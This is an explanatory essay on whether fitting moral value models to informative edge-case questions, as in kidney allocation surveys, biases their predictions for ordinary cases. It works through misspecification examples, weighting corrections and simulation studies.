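# Does Learning Values from Unusual Moral Cases Distort Them for Ordinary Situations?

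## How moral preferences are elicited, and why informative questions tend to be unusual

Moral preference elicitation means asking people to judge moral cases and fitting a model to their answers, so that the model can predict how the same people would judge further cases. Researchers have tried it on the allocation of donor kidneys, the delivery of donated food, the rationing of medical care and the behaviour of driverless cars. They usually want to build software whose decisions agree with the values of the people it affects. Answering takes time and effort, so researchers can ask each person only a few questions, and there are sound statistical reasons for asking about hard cases. The software itself will mostly meet easier or more familiar ones. Whether a model fitted to hard cases makes mistakes on these depends partly on the mathematics of the model and partly on how people think about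 strange situations.

### One kidney, two patients

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard set-up with a survey question about kidney allocation. The respondent chooses which of two patients should receive the one available kidney. Both would gain 25 years of life from the transplant. Patient A has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and would work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B has no elderly dependents, has waited one year and would work 30 hours a week.

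The standard analysis uses a *value model*, a fitted function that predicts which of several options a person or group would judge morally better. Here the model uses a patient's features to calculate a score, the patient's utility u, and predicts that the respondent will choose the patient with the higher score. In the most common version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting the model means finding the weights. A utility function in this sense need not be utilitarian. Keswani and colleagues note that a respondent who marks patients down for past misbehaviour also has one, although past misbehaviour is not a consequence of the transplant.

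Real answers waver, so many models turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The usual formula is the logistic or Bradley-Terry rule:

P(respondent chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. As an invented example, suppose a respondent's weights are 0.5 for each elderly dependent, 0.2 for each year of waiting, 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.005 for each weekly hour of work. Patient A then leads by 1.5 on dependents and 0.8 on waiting and trails by 0.1 on work, while the years of life cancel out. The difference is 2.2, which gives A a 90% chance. If we change only A's years of life gained, to 3, A's score falls by exactly 2.2, so the scores tie and the prediction drops to 50%.

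### Choosing the next question

The elicitation procedure starts with no answers. It presents a pair of patients, records the choice, and refits the weights to all the data so far, then repeats these steps until it reaches the question limit. The simplest way to choose the next pair is at random. *Active learning* instead uses the current fit to choose a pair based on how much the answer should improve the model.

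Actively choosing which cases to label can make a model much more accurate for the same number of labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier fitted to 30 randomly chosen points sorted 70% of the rest correctly, and one fitted to 30 actively chosen points sorted 90%. On a real task, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy was 81% with 30 actively chosen posts and 73% with 30 random ones. A gain of that size is a strong reason to choose questions actively when each label is a person's considered judgment about who should get a kidney.

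Two rules for choosing questions are common. The simpler one, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50/50. In one version that Keswani and colleagues tested, the program generates 1,000 new pairs at each step, computes the difference in score within each pair, and presents the pair whose difference is closest to zero, which is the one nearest to a tie.

The other rule picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*: the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters that an answer would bring. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed how to compute it from predictions alone:

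gain = h(average prediction) − average of h(prediction under each plausible setting of the weights)

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the weights were known exactly, because people answer inconsistently.

If a respondent is perfectly consistent, all the uncertainty in a prediction comes from not knowing the weights. The second term is then zero, and the gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer. The gain falls as the answer becomes more predictable. A question predicted at 50/50 yields 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, while one predicted at 90/10 yields 0.47 bits and one at 99/1 yields 0.08 bits. If most everyday moral choices have predictable answers, a program that follows this rule will mostly skip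 them.

Inconsistent respondents complicate this. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible, one giving A a 90% chance and the other 10%. The average prediction is 50/50, and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both settings give A a 50% chance, the average prediction is the same but the gain is zero, because the answer would be a coin toss under either setting. Houlsby and colleagues point out that rules which ignore the second term can keep choosing such cases. The information-gain rule favors questions on which the plausible settings confidently disagree, so it is less likely than uncertainty sampling to choose pure toss-ups.

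Balanced questions are still more informative in real data. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people the same kidney allocation questions up to twenty times over two weeks. In one pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited longer, while patient B would gain 5 years and had no elderly dependents. Agreement on A was 99.2%, so a new respondent's answer can give at most 0.07 bits of information to a model that already has the group's results. In another pair, A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three years. Answers to that pair split 52.9% to 47.1%, which makes about one bit available. Individuals gave their own more frequent answer only about 86% of the time, and by a rough calculation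 this inconsistency removes at most 0.57 bits. That leaves about 0.4 bits, roughly six times the maximum for the first pair.

How informative a question is depends on how different the options are, as well as on how close the choice is. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) observe that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical or too unlike to compare. Their response model therefore favours options that are moderately far apart, but they note that the usual logistic rule, with a constant level of noise, favours options that are far apart. Combined with a preference for questions whose answers are close to 50/50, the usual rule favours moral cases with large differences that point in opposite directions. An example is a choice between two patients: one has several dependents, a long wait and little life to gain, and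 the other has no dependents, no wait and decades to gain. Such a pair makes an excellent question, but a transplant programme may seldom see one.

### Four things "edge case" can mean

The argument so far concerns ties, but people also use "edge case" to mean other things.

| Sense | What makes the case unusual | Example from kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly tied | The considerations on the two sides almost balance | Ten more years of life against a dependent and a longer wait |
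| Rare | The case seldom comes up where the value model will be used | A patient who is the sole carer for three elderly relatives |
| Artificial | Someone made it up, and the combination of features may not exist | A patient who would gain no years of life but would work 50 hours a week |
| Extreme in its stakes | Far more hangs on the answer than in most decisions | The patient who goes without may die waiting |

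These properties do not always occur together. The pair that split respondents 52.9% to 47.1% describes two unremarkable patients, so a question can be highly informative without being contrived. A contrived question can also be uninformative. As an attention check, Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would *lose* years of life from the transplant. Those cases are highly artificial, and they reveal almost nothing about anyone's values because everyone who is paying attention answers the same way. Cases with extreme stakes can be common, since every kidney decision is a matter of life and death and allocation software makes such decisions routinely. A *sacrificial dilemma* such as the trolley problem, in which harming one person would save several, is extreme, artificial and, for nearly any system, rare, but whether it is also nearly tied depends on the respondent.

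Whether a case is rare or ordinary therefore depends on the *target distribution*, which is how often each kind of case occurs where the value model will be used. An *ordinary case* is the kind the system will mostly handle there.

Whether active learning's questions are unusual in ways beyond being near-ties depends on where the candidate questions come from. A system can choose from cases that really occurred or invent cases by combining feature values freely. Settles recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang had a program generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many were hybrids with no recognizable symbol. Invented patients would look less odd, since any row of numbers can pass for a description of a patient. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 46 of the 60 pairs in each session combined values at random, and the possible values included 0 years of life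 gained and 50 hours of work. Random questions like these are not ordinary, because they are drawn from a grid of possible values that isn't based on the patients on a waiting list.

A pool of real cases limits this kind of strangeness, since every question in it describes something that happened, but some of those cases can still be rare. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) found that choosing cases by information gain about a model's parameters can select the most obscure ones in a pool. Accuracy fell as they enlarged the pool, because a bigger pool contains more obscure cases. This happens because the formula for information gain has no term for how the model will be used. They construct an example in which information about the model grows without limit while information about the cases of interest shrinks to zero.

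That example uses a very flexible model, and the point is weaker for the simple value models common in this field. A linear model uses the same few weights for every prediction, so an answer about an unusual pair of patients usually also makes its predictions for ordinary pairs more precise. This is the main statistical reason to think edge cases might do no harm.

A direct remedy, proposed by Bickford Smith and colleagues, is to score each candidate question by how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about the answers to cases drawn from the target distribution. In their experiments this beat the usual rule across a range of datasets, with the largest gains when the pool held many irrelevant cases. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to clinicians who compare pairs of treatment outcome profiles, choosing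 each comparison by its expected information gain averaged over the target population. Both methods need a sample of the cases that will arise in use, or at least a usable description of them. A registry could supply one for kidney patients, but it is much less clear what the sample would be for a general-purpose assistant.

### Three routes to a questionnaire full of edge cases

Algorithms are the most studied way to choose informative questions, but researchers also choose them by hand. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation and gave each of them three comparisons. A short program built the first by setting two features the participant had just named as relevant against each other. One patient might have three dependents and one year of waiting, for example,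 and the other no dependents and seven years of waiting. The team took the other two comparisons from the earlier survey, picking ones on which many respondents had changed their answers over time. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. The paper describes such trade-offs as "methodologically desirable" because they bring out how people decide under uncertainty. That seems right for interviews about reasoning, since a question that takes no reasoning to answer reveals little about how a person reasons. The best-known hand-designed questionnaire of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online survey of crash dilemmas for driverless cars.

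The third route is to have a language model write the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one condition, they prompted it to "generate the most informative edge case" beyond those already covered, and gave the example of a person starving to death who takes bread that would otherwise go to waste. One of the resulting questions was about stealing for a family, rather than for oneself, from a large corporation that would not notice the loss.

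To produce such a question, the model is prompted to be informative and relies on its own notion of an edge case, without calculating information gain. The resulting case may be unusual in any of the four senses, or in several at once. The researchers also wrote the moral test cases by hand, so the experiment can show how well the answers predicted further judgments about stolen bread, but not how well they would predict judgments about situations people commonly face.

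### What would count as distortion

A value model fitted to thirty answers will make mistakes whatever the questions were. Finding errors on ordinary cases is therefore not enough to convict the edge cases, and a fair test needs a comparison:

distortion = (error on ordinary cases after n answers about edge cases) − (error on ordinary cases after n answers about ordinary cases)

Learning from edge cases distorts a value model if the model then mispredicts more ordinary choices than it would have after the same number of ordinary questions. Suppose a model fitted to 30 edge cases mispredicts 12% of ordinary choices. If 30 ordinary questions would have left the error at 9%, the distortion is three percentage points. If they would have left it at 15%, the edge cases helped. The second outcome is plausible because ordinary questions with obvious answers may carry so little information that the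 model barely improves. The questions used for comparison must be drawn from the target distribution. Random combinations of features are easier to obtain, but they are a different baseline.

The error measure also matters. Keswani and colleagues score their simulated elicitations by how often the fitted model makes the same choice as the simulated person and by how close the fitted weights are to the true ones. These measures can diverge on ordinary cases. In the kidney example, halving the weight on dependents cuts A's lead from 2.2 to 1.45 but doesn't change the predicted choice. If most ordinary cases are that lopsided, a model with inaccurate weights can still choose correctly nearly all the time. But it would be a poor guide to what the person cares about, and it would fail on the balanced cases that do occur.

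One of two mechanisms that could produce distortion is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases differs between training and use but the right answer to each case stays the same. For example, covariate shift occurs when a questionnaire is full of close calls and the waiting list is full of clear ones, provided that the respondent would judge any given pair of cases the same way in both settings. It does lasting damage mainly when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the way the person judges.

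Under *concept shift*, the relation between a case's recorded features and people's answers differs between training and use. The kidney interviews in the 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Some participants gave weight only to young dependents, but the profiles recorded just the number of dependents. A respondent who reads "2 dependents" and pictures small children will favour that patient. If patients on the real waiting list mostly have teenage dependents, the same entry should lead to a different answer. A strange or contrived case could have a similar effect if people treat it as a puzzle or doubt that its stipulations hold.

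Better-aimed questions or a more flexible model can deal with covariate shift. More answers to the same kind of question do not help with concept shift, because the answers, though accurate, describe a relation that does not hold where the model will be used.

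## Statistical theory: when unrepresentative questions bias a value model

A linear value model uses the same weights for unusual and ordinary cases, so learning from unusual cases can make its predictions about ordinary ones more precise but can also introduce error. Which effect matters more depends mostly on whether some setting of the weights would reproduce the person's judgments. If so, the model is well specified, and statistical theory gives little reason to worry about which cases the questions describe. Otherwise, the fitted weights depend on which questions are asked, and the most informative questions can produce weights that predict the person's judgments about ordinary cases poorly.

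### When some setting of the weights is right

Suppose a respondent rates how strongly they condemn an act, from 0 to 1, based only on the severity of the harm, x, which also runs from 0 to 1. The model predicts a rating of bx, where b is the only weight to learn. Suppose the model is correct and the true weight is 0.75.

For a question at any severity x above zero, dividing the answer by x then gives the right weight, 0.75, plus some noise. Dividing by x also magnifies the noise when x is small. If answers scatter equally at every severity, one answer about x = 1 gives as much information about the weight b as 16 answers about x = 0.25, or as three answers about ordinary cases spread evenly from 0 to 1. A questionnaire made up entirely of the most extreme case would therefore give the right weight for mild cases too, and would need about a third as many answers as a representative one.

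*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) found much the same in three simulated tasks: fitting a curve, locating hidden sound sources, and estimating how a drug passes through the body. When the model was well specified, the mismatch between the questions and the test cases had no noticeable effect on the error. In the drug task, choosing questions by expected information gain cut the error faster than choosing them at random. In the sound task, the two methods did about equally well, perhaps because information gain is hard to estimate when there are many unknowns.

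This reassurance holds only if the questions vary enough to determine every weight and the whole model is right, including its account of the noise. If both patients in every pair have waited equally long, no number of answers will reveal the weight on waiting. Tang and colleagues list omitted variables, mistaken assumptions about noise and overly simple model classes among the common causes of misspecification. Value models can have all three problems. Patient profiles may leave out the ages of dependents, the logistic rule assumes constant noise, and a weighted sum can't represent a factor whose importance depends on another factor.

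### A wrong model, worked through

The model is still bx, but true condemnation is now x², so the respondent gives a harm of half the maximum severity only a quarter of the maximum condemnation. No value of b makes bx equal to x² everywhere. Ordinary cases are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we assume for now that there are enough answers for the noise to average out.

A program that chooses questions by expected information gain uses the model bx in its calculations. Under that model, more severe cases are always more informative about b, so the program asks about x = 1 every time. True condemnation there is 1, which gives b = 1. The mean squared error on ordinary cases is then

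∫₀¹ (x − x²)² dx = 1/30 ≈ 0.033

Ordinary questions give a different slope. The least-squares fit is

b = ∫₀¹ x · x² dx / ∫₀¹ x² dx = (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

and its mean squared error is 0.0125. The difference, about 0.021, is *active learning bias*: extra error on the target distribution that remains because the questions were chosen for informativeness. More answers about x = 1 do not reduce it.

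| Questions | Fitted model | Mean squared error on ordinary cases | Prediction at x = 0.25 (truth 0.0625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at x = 1 | x | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Half at x = 1, half ordinary | 0.94x | 0.024 | 0.23 |
| All ordinary | 0.75x | 0.0125 | 0.19 |
| x = 0.5 and x = 1, with a squared term in the model | x² | 0 | 0.0625 |

At x = 0.25, the model trained on extreme cases rates the harm four times too high, and the model trained on ordinary cases rates it three times too high. This difference can change decisions. Suppose software must judge whether a benefit worth 0.2 on the same scale justifies a harm of severity 0.25. The respondent would say yes, since the harm counts for only 0.0625. The model trained on ordinary cases also gives a yes, because it rates the harm at 0.19, but the model trained on extreme cases rates it at 0.25 and gives a no. If the software only had to say which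 of two harms was worse, either slope would always give the right answer.

Mixing in ordinary questions reduces the bias by less than their share of the questionnaire. An answer's weight in estimating the slope is proportional to x². Since x² averages one third over ordinary cases, an extreme answer has three times the weight of an average ordinary one. A questionnaire split evenly between the two therefore gives b = 0.94, three quarters of the way from 0.75 to 1. Even if only one question in ten is extreme, the slope moves a quarter of the way.

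The bias can still be worth accepting when answers are few and noisy. Suppose each answer varies around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5. By a rough calculation, extreme questions give a lower expected error than ordinary ones up to about ten answers, because they allow a more precise estimate of b. With thirty answers, the expected error is about 0.036 for extreme questions and 0.022 for ordinary ones. When answers are less noisy, ordinary questions start to give the lower error after fewer answers.

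Adding a squared term to the model removes the problem. The model becomes bx + cx², and answers at x = 0.5 and x = 1 give b = 0 and c = 1, which is correct for every case. Those two severities are also the most informative pair of questions for the larger model if the noise is constant and little is known about the weights beforehand. So choosing the most informative questions does no harm here once the model has the right terms.

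### Why a weighted sum is probably the wrong shape

The example would matter little if people's moral judgments were weighted sums, but Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) gives a reason to doubt that they are. Kagan criticizes a style of argument in ethics best known from a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the cases and Kagan's reply. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people see no moral difference between the two men. Rachels infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse, something else must explain it.

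The inference works only if a factor that makes no difference in one matched pair makes none in any other. Kagan traces this to the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. He has two main objections. Killing could seem much worse than letting die in another matched pair, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite conclusion. It is also unclear why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function. Frances Kamm defends a related principle of "contextual interaction", on which a property can behave differently in different contexts.

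Fitting a single weight to a feature is a numerical version of Rachels's inference, because the model estimates the weight from the pairs in the questionnaire and then applies it to every other pair. Suppose a respondent thinks a dependent matters in proportion to how long the patient would be there to care for them, at 0.1 points for each year of life gained. A model fitted to questions about patients who would gain 20 years will give a dependent a weight of 2 points. If most patients on the real list would gain 5 years, the right weight for them is 0.5, so the model gives a dependent four times the weight it should. A term that multiplies dependents by years would fix this, but a plain weighted sum has no such term.

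A factor's effect can even change sign. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. To match this view, a weighted sum would need a positive weight on happiness for virtuous people and a negative one for vicious people. If all the questions concerned virtuous people, the fitted weight would be positive, and the model would get every comparison between happy and unhappy vicious people backwards.

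Brown thinks Kagan's objection defeats only a naive form of additivity, which double-counts whatever two factors have in common. On his more careful definition, the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of the part of "X and Y" that doesn't overlap with X. This definition is compatible with the Kantian view and with almost any ranking of complete situations. But Brown's construction has as many basic parts as there are complete situations to evaluate, so a value model with ten yes-or-no features would need up to 1,024 numbers, whereas a weighted sum needs only ten weights. Additivity in his sense may well be true, but we can't infer from it that a short list of weights is enough.

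Philosophers still disagree about additivity. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends it, though he acknowledges that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. His version applies to things an agent values for their own sake, such as being free from pain, but the features in a patient profile are rarely of that kind. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021) argues against additivity on the grounds that an additive model can handle cases where either of two factors is enough to make an act obligatory, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds of case.

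These arguments are about morality, while a value model only has to predict people's judgments, and people might add up considerations even if morality doesn't work that way. But the arguments rest on intuitions about cases, which are the kind of judgments a value model should reproduce, so they are decent evidence that some people's judgments involve interactions between considerations. They don't establish how large a weighted sum's errors would be. Within a narrow range of cases, a weighted sum may approximate interacting considerations quite well, just as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The approximation is only good near the cases used to fit it, which is a reason to fit it on the cases where people will use it.

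### Three parts of the error

Tang and colleagues split a misspecified model's error into three parts. Let "truth" be the person's actual judgment of a case, "best" the prediction from the parameter setting that does best on the target distribution, and "fitted" the prediction of the model learned from the questions. Averaging over ordinary cases,

error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (fitted − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (fitted − best)

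The first part, misspecification bias, does not depend on which questions are used. The second, estimation bias, measures how far the fitted model is from the best available one. The third, error amplification or de-amplification, is positive when the other two errors tend to be in the same direction and negative when they tend to cancel.

In the worked example, the best slope is 0.75, which gives a misspecification bias of 0.0125. Asking only about x = 1 moves the slope to 1, which adds an estimation bias of 0.0208. The third part is zero because the model is a least-squares line with no restriction on its slope, so the total is the 0.033 found above. Tang and colleagues point out that the third part no longer vanishes for nonlinear models, and a value model that turns differences in score into probabilities is nonlinear.

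They also prove an upper limit on the error, which is a ratio multiplied by a sum. The ratio is how common a case is in use divided by how common it is among the questions, taken for the case where this is largest. The sum is the square of the worst misspecification error, plus a term that shrinks as answers accumulate, minus a multiple of the average product of the two errors on the questioned cases. In a well-specified model, only the shrinking term remains, so an unrepresentative questionnaire slows learning at worst. In a misspecified model, part of the sum can remain however many answers are collected, and the ratio multiplies it. Tang and colleagues credit Sloman and colleagues with observing a similar dependence on both misspecification and shift in earlier simulations of adaptive questioning.

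The limit can be far above the actual error. For the half-and-half questionnaire, the ratio is 2, and with unlimited answers the limit is about 0.22, nine times the actual error of 0.024. If every question is at x = 1, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. Tang and colleagues leave open how tight the limit usually is. The limit is better evidence about which properties of a questionnaire matter than about how much error to expect.

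### Choosing questions for a model that may be wrong

The subtracted product in the limit reflects whether two errors have the same direction. Suppose the truth for some case is 0.5, the best setting predicts 0.6 and the current fit predicts 0.7. The best setting is above the truth and the current fit is above the best setting, so a question that pulls the fit down towards 0.6 also brings it closer to the truth. If the current fit were 0.5, the two errors would cancel, and pulling the fit up towards 0.6 would make this prediction worse. Tang and colleagues call cases like the first de-amplifying, and recommend asking about them.

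R-IDeA, a rule for choosing questions, multiplies three scores for each candidate question. Informativeness is the usual expected information gain. Representativeness is higher if adding the question would make the set of questions more like a sample from the target distribution, and the parameter λ controls how much this counts. De-amplification is harder to score because neither the truth nor the best setting is known. The program instead trains a rival model that fits the answers so far but stays some distance from the current model's predictions. A candidate gets a high score if the two models disagree strongly about it, and the threshold τ determines how much disagreement is enough.

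The link between disagreement and de-amplification is incomplete, because the size of a disagreement does not determine its direction. For example, if the truth is 0.5 and the best setting predicts 0.6 while the current fit predicts 0.2, the disagreement is large but the two errors have opposite signs. So the rule is probably best treated as a heuristic and judged by how well it performs.

The full rule did well in the main comparisons. In the curve-fitting task, a straight-line model was fitted to a quadratic using ten questions. Choosing questions by information gain alone gave more error than choosing them at random from the test distribution. Adding representativeness as a criterion gave less error than either, and the full rule gave the least. The full rule also did best in the sound and drug tasks, even though its questions there were the *least* representative of any method's. Matching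 the target distribution is therefore not the only way to protect a misspecified model.

The rule's performance depended heavily on its settings, though. In the sound task, it did worse than random questions at λ = 1. In the drug task, it did better than random questions at λ = 1 but worse at λ = 0.25. It also did worse at λ = 0.25 when Tang and colleagues made the curve-fitting model more badly wrong by adding a cubic term to the true curve. They have no systematic way to choose the settings. None of the tasks involved human judgments, so someone eliciting moral preferences would have to guess the settings without knowing how wrong the model was. Random questions from the target distribution look like a sensible default in that position, unless very few questions can be asked.

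### Reweighting the answers

One can also keep the informative questions and change how much each answer counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies each answer's influence on the fit by how common its case is in use divided by how common it is among the questions.

Now suppose there are only two kinds of case, mild ones with x = 0.25 and severe ones with x = 1. When the model is used, 90% of cases are mild, but a questionnaire of 20 has 2 mild questions and 18 severe ones. True condemnation is still x² and the model is still bx. The unweighted fit gives b = 0.99, while representative questions would give 0.73. Importance weighting gives each mild answer a weight of 9 and each severe answer a weight of 1/9, which brings b back to 0.73.

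Weighting the answers this way increases variance. Two answers now carry 90% of the total weight, so the fit will be much worse if the respondent was distracted for one of them. By a standard approximation, the 20 weighted answers are about as reliable as two and a half equally weighted ones, so much of the benefit of asking informative questions is lost.

Adaptive questioning adds a complication. When a program picks cases from a pool without repeating any, each choice changes the chances of the later ones, and simple importance weights no longer give the right average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived two corrected estimators of a model's average error over the whole pool. Both are right on average, but the first gives earlier answers more weight for no good reason. The second removes this quirk and usually varies less. For a pool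 of N cases and M answers, it gives the m-th answer the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the program chose that case. Under purely random choice every weight is 1. With 30 answers from a pool of 1,000, a first question ten times likelier than under random choice gets a weight of about 0.13, and one that was ten times less likely gets about 9.7.

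The correction works only if every remaining case has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring question violates this condition, but Farquhar and colleagues note that such a rule is easy to adapt, for example by choosing at random a small fraction of the time. If the program never asks about some group of cases, the weighted estimate leaves out exactly the error on that group. If every question is at x = 1, no weights can move the slope away from 1, because the answers contain no information about milder harms.

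The estimators also correct only for how questions are selected from the pool. If the pool consists of invented patients, the weights recover only what the model would have learned from random questions about invented patients. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to matter less when the available data represent the test cases poorly, because that mismatch will tend to outweigh the bias from active selection.

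In linear regression, training with the corrected estimators lowered error, and a small number of answers was enough for a nearly optimal fit. For neural networks of about 80,000 parameters that classified images, the correction made no difference or slightly worsened performance. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network overfits, meaning it matches its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the training error look too high. Correcting only the bias from active learning leaves nothing to offset the bias from overfitting.

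Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a kind of network that overfits less. If the biases had been cancelling, the correction should have helped such a network, at least on the datasets where little overfitting remained, but it had almost no effect. Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra variance from weighting offset whatever the correction gained. They also argue that overfitting is itself a form of variance, so it can't cancel a bias. On both accounts, weighting should help small, inflexible models most, and most value models for moral preferences are small and inflexible. Neither account gives much reason to expect a benefit for large networks.

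Van Tulder and Loog (2022) show in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that choosing questions with a simple model and later fitting a richer one to the answers can fail, even with correct importance weights. They arranged two categories along a line in four clusters. A single cut-off could separate the two large clusters in the middle, but the tiny cluster at each end belonged to the opposite category from its large neighbour. A linear classifier cannot classify the end clusters correctly, so it selected questions mostly from the middle. A more flexible classifier could have learned the end clusters, but with small samples it did worse when trained on those answers than on a random selection. On four existing datasets, some pairs of classifiers could share answers without loss and others could not.

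Adding interaction terms to a value model after the survey is finished carries the same risk. In the worked example, answers about x = 1 show only that b + c = 1. A team that added the squared term afterwards could not separate the effect of x from that of x², however many of those answers it had.

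## Simulations: adaptive questioning tested on artificial respondents

A misspecified model can end up with worse weights after informative questions than after ordinary ones, but it is hard to tell from the formulas what happens over a whole survey, where each answer affects the choice of the next question. Researchers have studied this with simulations, in which a program answers the questions using values they gave it. They can then compare the fitted model with those values, which they can't do for real people because nobody knows their true weights.

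### Two hundred gambles

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people deciding whether to accept bets. The choices are not moral ones, but the procedure is the same as for kidney allocation, with questions picked by expected information gain. The researchers generated 200 gambles at random. Each offers a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L, and the respondent can accept it or take nothing. The fitted model assumes expected utility theory, in the simple form

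V = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

The only unknown is α, which lies between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less a large sum counts relative to a small one. A logistic rule turns V into the probability of accepting.

When the simulated respondents did follow this formula, adaptive and random questions both led to the best value of α, and adaptive questions got there faster. Sloman and colleagues then made the respondents follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's actual choices between gambles better:

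V = w(p) × G^α − Λ × w(1 − p) × L^α, where w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here Λ, between 1 and 2, makes losses count for more than equal gains, and γ, between 0 and 1, inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. No value of α in the first formula can match how such a respondent chooses. In 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, adaptive questioning now ended with higher error than random questioning. Error here means how improbable the respondent's choices were under the fitted model, averaged over all 200 gambles.

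An invented respondent with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5 shows how the choice of questions matters. One gamble has a 20% chance of winning $100 and an 80% chance of losing $10. A second reverses the gains and losses, with an 80% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Both are good questions under expected utility theory, because people with high and low α should answer them differently. But the model would estimate α at 0.58 after many answers about the first gamble and at 0.77 after many answers about the second. The respondent accepts a plainer bet, an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, 47% of the time. The model predicts 72% if it learned from the first gamble and 89% if it learned from the second.

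Sloman and colleagues drew the random questions in this study from the same 200 gambles they used to measure the error. The comparison is therefore structured as a test of distortion should be, with randomly generated gambles standing in for ordinary cases.

Sloman and colleagues also measured how the bias grows as the model gets worse, by fitting straight lines to 1,000 simulated quadratic curves. The correlation between the bias and the distance from the true curve to the best straight line was 0.95. In this kind of regression, the answers don't affect which questions are most informative, so the bias here must come from where the questions lie, not from early answers steering later questions.

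### Why assuming noisier answers helped

The logistic rule in the gamble simulations multiplies V by a sensitivity parameter, ε. The simulated respondents had ε = 1. When Sloman and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in the fitted model, which corresponds to much noisier choices than the respondents made, the disadvantage of adaptive questioning disappeared.

The main explanation is that a model that allows for noise makes less confident predictions, so its errors are smaller when its formula is wrong. In the invented example, the respondent actually accepts the plainer bet 47% of the time. The model with ε = 1 predicted 72% after learning from one gamble and 89% after learning from the other. With ε = 0.1, it would predict 51% and 62%. The choice of questions still matters, but less. In the regression simulations, the assumed noise also changed which questions the program picked. Each answer reduced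 the uncertainty by less, so the program's starting assumptions about the weights influenced its choices for longer.

Assuming more noise is a limited remedy. Sloman and colleagues define the bias relative to the best performance the assumed kind of model can achieve, and that performance may be worse when the assumed noise is too high. The gap between adaptive and random questions can therefore close without the predictions getting any better. They also acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from a limited number of answers. In a further simulation with yes-or-no answers, assuming more noise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

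### A bias that can arise with the right model

Adaptive questions can bias the weights even when the model's formula is correct, depending on the estimation method. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) found this bias in a method that market researchers use to estimate how much buyers value each product feature. Respondents rate how strongly they prefer one product to another, and the program keeps choosing pairs predicted to be nearly tied.

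A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a respondent considers a dependent worth 3 points and a long wait worth 2. The program first asks how much more a dependent strengthens a patient's claim than a long wait does. The true answer is 1, but the respondent errs by 2 points and is equally likely to say 3 or −1. The program then asks directly about whichever feature now looks less important, because that question should be closer to a tie. Suppose the respondent answers this one accurately.

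- After an answer of 3, the wait looks less important. The respondent says it is worth 2, and the program infers that a dependent is worth 2 + 3 = 5.
- After an answer of −1, the dependent looks less important. The respondent says it is worth 3, and the program infers that the wait is worth 3 + 1 = 4.

The estimates average 4 for the dependent and 3 for the wait. Both are a point too high, which inflates the more important feature by a third and the less important one by half. If the program had asked about the same feature each time, the errors would have cancelled out. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it. Similarly, a program that picks the question with the smallest predicted difference tends to pick one whose difference it has underestimated.

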